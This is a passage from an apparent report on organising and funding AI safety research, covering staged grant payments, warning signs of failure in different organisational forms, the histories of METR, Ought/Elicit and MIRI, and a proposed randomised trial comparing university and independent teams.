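The reserve mainly protects against salaries being higher than assumed. If the tool's staff cost as much as the midpoint of METR's range, the project would need about $44 million, and the extra $9 million would use nearly two-thirds of the reserve. Paying the on-demand price for the 12 theory groups' chips would add only $1.1 million. Newer chips are a bigger risk. Sarı found that the median price of the latest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the selection of chips for rent also changed.

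### Releasing the money in stages

All 12 theory groups keep their basic funding for four years, and the review after two years decides only which of them grow. A group can therefore abandon a poor idea without losing its funding, a freedom that seems to have helped the Howard Hughes investigators. But a lead may also keep pursuing a failed idea for two more years. The eight groups that don't grow would cost roughly $12 million over those two years.

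The funder doubles a group's funding if outsiders have adopted its ideas or if its predictions have held. Citations are weak evidence of adoption, since people cite fashionable work without using it. It would be better evidence if a group the funder doesn't support could point to an experiment it designed differently because of the ideas.

To test predictions, each group writes down how particular models will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and the two assessment staff then run the experiments. Suppose a simple rule of thumb gets 60% of such predictions right, and one group gets 17 out of 20. A theory no better than the rule would do that well about 1.6% of the time. But if 12 groups take the test and none has a theory better than the rule, the chance that at least one does that well is about 18%. The staff should therefore give a group 20 new predictions to make before doubling it.

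Doubling four groups requires four more leads. Under the supervision model, with two juniors per lead and a 10% promotion rate, the groups would produce only about one lead in two years and would have to recruit the other three from outside.

The tool has clearer stages because people can try it. The funder commits the full $35 million in writing at the start but pays it in four parts. The written commitment means the founders do not have to look for new donors halfway through.

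| Month | Payment | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.6m | A gap that Inspect and Hawk leave open, and three outside groups willing to test early versions |
| 12 | $9.8m | A working version with which an outside group can reproduce published scores unaided |
| 24 | $9.8m | Ten outside organisations that used it in the past three months, at least five with no money from this funder |
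| 36 | $9.8m | Continued use without help from staff, and an organisation that has agreed to maintain it |

The team can revise its technical milestones in between, as Convergent's FROs do. If it misses a condition, the funder pays for three more months, about $2.4 million, while the two sides decide whether to fix the project or close it. Stopping the money immediately would drive away engineers the project might need if it continues.

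Every review also takes a grantmaker's time. Luke Muehlhauser estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving moves $30 million in their first year, or about $600,000 per working week. This plan has 15 reviews in four years, 12 of theory groups and three of the tool. If each took a grantmaker two weeks, the reviews could delay up to $18 million in other grants. That is a good reason to pay assessment staff to gather the evidence, and a strong reason not to demand quarterly milestones from 13 grantees.

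### The same budget with half as many leads

Before any theory group doubles, the plan needs 16 research leads, 12 for theory and four for the tool. Suppose the funder can find only six for theory and two for the tool.

Theory shrinks by half, because each lead can still supervise only two juniors. The tool team shrinks less, from 20 people to 14, because its work is well specified and each lead could supervise six engineers instead of four. In four years it would complete 49 of the 70 person-years of work, and it would need another year and a half to finish.

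| | 16 leads | 8 leads |
|---|---|---|
| Theory groups | 12 | 6 |
| Theory staff in the first two years | 36 | 18 |
| Tool staff at full size | 20 | 14 |
| Time to finish the tool | 4 years | 5.5 years |
| Chance that at least one theory group succeeds | 72% | 47% |
| Money the plan can use in four years | $86m | $54m |
| Money left, including the reserve | $14m | $46m |

The fifth row assumes that each group has a 10% chance of finding a useful theory, independently of the others. Nobody knows the real chance, but the loss from having fewer attempts would be similar if it were some other low value.

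The funder now has $32 million more left over than planned. Giving each theory lead five juniors would restore the headcount to 36 but not the number of ideas under test, and the juniors would get much less supervision. Moving the money to the tool would be a version of Wentworth's streetlight, since the tool would receive it only because it is easier to expand.

It would be better to set aside about $11 million to finish the tool and use the other $21 million to recruit theory leads from physics, mathematics or industry. An independent theory team costs $5.4 million over four years, so $21 million would support nearly four more. If the funder can't find four suitable people, it should hold the money. AI agents could replace some of the missing engineers on the tool, but on theory teams they would mostly add to the results waiting for a lead to check.

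### Signs of failure

A group can meet its budget, publish regularly and still be failing. The likely failure differs by form, because each form rewards something different.

| Form | Sign of failure | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial research laboratory | Leads who only manage | Hours per week each lead spends on research, compared with a year earlier |
| Focused research organisation | Milestones met but irrelevant | Share of intended users who say, before each milestone, that reaching it would change their work; number still using the product three months after staff stop helping them |
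| Startup-style team | Research that follows revenue | Share of research hours spent on questions in the original plan that no customer pays for |
| Academic group | Papers without users | Number of outside groups that have run the code or changed an experiment because of a paper, two years after publication |
| In-house safety team | Abandoned long-term questions | Staff and share of computing assigned to questions with no use in the next model, checked against last year's list |

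Most of these measurements need a record from before the trouble started. A startup that rewrites its plan after every funding round will always appear to be following it, so the funder should keep the first version. A developer can disband an in-house team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team, but it may move staff off the team's long-term questions well before that. Outside funders usually can't see how a developer assigns its staff, though embedded evaluators could ask.

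Users should report their use to the funder directly, because a team whose next payment depends on having ten users has a reason to count a friend who installed the software once. A lead under pressure may also overstate the hours spent on research, so junior staff should report those hours as well.

No single bad reading justifies closing a group. A theory group may go two years without a user because its idea is difficult, and a lead may spend six months hiring and then return to research. Two bad readings a year apart are much more worrying if the group has not changed its plan between them.

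### Three organisations that changed form

METR began as ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would become a separate nonprofit, and did so on 4 December. The stated reason was that its incubation at ARC was ending. The separation also suits the work, since evaluation needs engineers, model access and regular reports, and theory needs little of that.

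The new organisation raised money quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million in October 2024, and by August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. ARC Evals might have raised as much without leaving, because demand for evaluation was growing. But as a separate body, METR could set its own rules on conflicts of interest. It takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free tokens from them, and it says independent funding is crucial to its choice of research.

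METR also dealt early with the risk that its research leader, Beth Barnes, would spend all her time managing. In April 2024 Emma Abele became executive director, and Barnes moved to head of research.

Ought changed from a research nonprofit to a company. Its main product was Elicit, an AI tool that finds papers and extracts information from them. Before the change, staff said in Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that they were trying out donations from individual users and might later sell related products. On 25 September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit, and transferred most of its staff there.

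The board said that a company could raise money and expand, and that the shares Ought received made the sale financially prudent. Three directors without a stake in the company, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision with legal advice and an independent valuation. This process is a good model for any nonprofit whose staff would benefit from such a sale. Elicit raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 users a month.

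The change worked if the goal was a tool with users. Its effect on work on Ought's original question, how to use machine learning to help people reach good answers to hard questions, is less clear. Elicit kept that mission, but customers will pay for faster literature searches whether or not the tool helps with questions whose answers nobody can check. Ought expected to do very little for several years, and to resume only if Elicit returned profits.

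Others have since done the same. Luthien, which came out of Catalyze's incubator, became a public benefit corporation partly because its accelerator required a for-profit and partly because grants moved more slowly than the market for coding agents.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept its legal form but changed its work. Its strategy update (MIRI, 2024) describes its main research from 2017 to 2020 as "engineering-heavy". The researchers wanted to build AI on new foundations that people could understand and align, without relying on ordinary machine learning. In December 2019 they reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, executive director Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed".

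Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, but he thought the work was too slow given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others explored new ideas. MIRI began to scale back its alignment programme around then and turned to policy and public communication in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that its leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI. One staff member disagreed in the strategy update, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength over the longer term.

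The history is only weak evidence for the warning against treating a preparadigmatic problem as engineering, because the project might have failed in any organisational form. Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether it would have. MIRI kept most of this research private by default, so outsiders could not adopt its ideas or test its predictions, and a funder applying the two criteria for theory groups in 2019 would have had no evidence to use. Reviewers bound to secrecy could have provided some of that evidence.

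MIRI was also slow to change direction: more than two years passed between Soares's verdict and the new strategy. MIRI (2024) reports spending at least $5.4 million every year from 2019 to 2023, though this also paid for other work. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee gave a personal view of a research push in 2020–21, apparently the last part of the same effort. The employee thought it had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing, and added that smaller, clearer projects work out more often.

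### A comparison nobody has made

There seems to be no controlled comparison of organisational forms in AI safety. Founders choose their own form, and funders tend to support theorists through grants and engineers through FROs, so a difference in results may come from the people or the problem rather than the form. There are also too few large laboratories to compare, and some organisations, such as Ought, change form over time. Researchers don't agree on how to score the results either, so a larger sample would not be enough.

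A trial could still compare two forms that one problem might suit equally well. Interpretability is a good candidate, because both university groups and small independent teams do it. The trial could work like this:

1. Several funders run a joint open call. Applicants say in advance whether they would accept either form, and universities agree to host any team assigned to them.
2. Reviewers choose 40 teams that deserve funding and would accept either form, then match them in 20 pairs with similar topics and experience.
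3. A coin toss decides which team in each pair goes to a university and which becomes independent. Both receive $1 million a year for two years.
4. After two years and again after four, outside researchers read each pair's results with the names and employers removed, and pick the more useful set. Other staff count outside users and repeat the main experiments.

One form would have to win at least 15 of the 20 pairs for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A form that wins 80% of such pairs in the long run would reach that threshold in about 80% of trials, while one that wins 60% would reach it in only about 13%. A trial of this size can therefore find a large difference but could easily miss a modest one. The 12 theory groups in the $100 million example would make only six pairs, and one form would have to win all six to meet the same standard.

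The grants would cost $80 million, a little over 4% of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, and nearly all of it would pay for research that funders might have supported anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's first call funded 60 projects, so 40 teams is realistic, but it may be hard to find enough that would accept either form. Such teams may also be unusually flexible, so the result might not apply to a professor who would never leave a university.

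Funders could begin with a cheaper trial that changes only the length of their ordinary grants. They could toss a coin to decide which successful applicants receive four years of funding and which receive two years with a chance of renewal, at the same amount per year. Nobody would have to change employer, and any funder that makes grants to small groups could take part.
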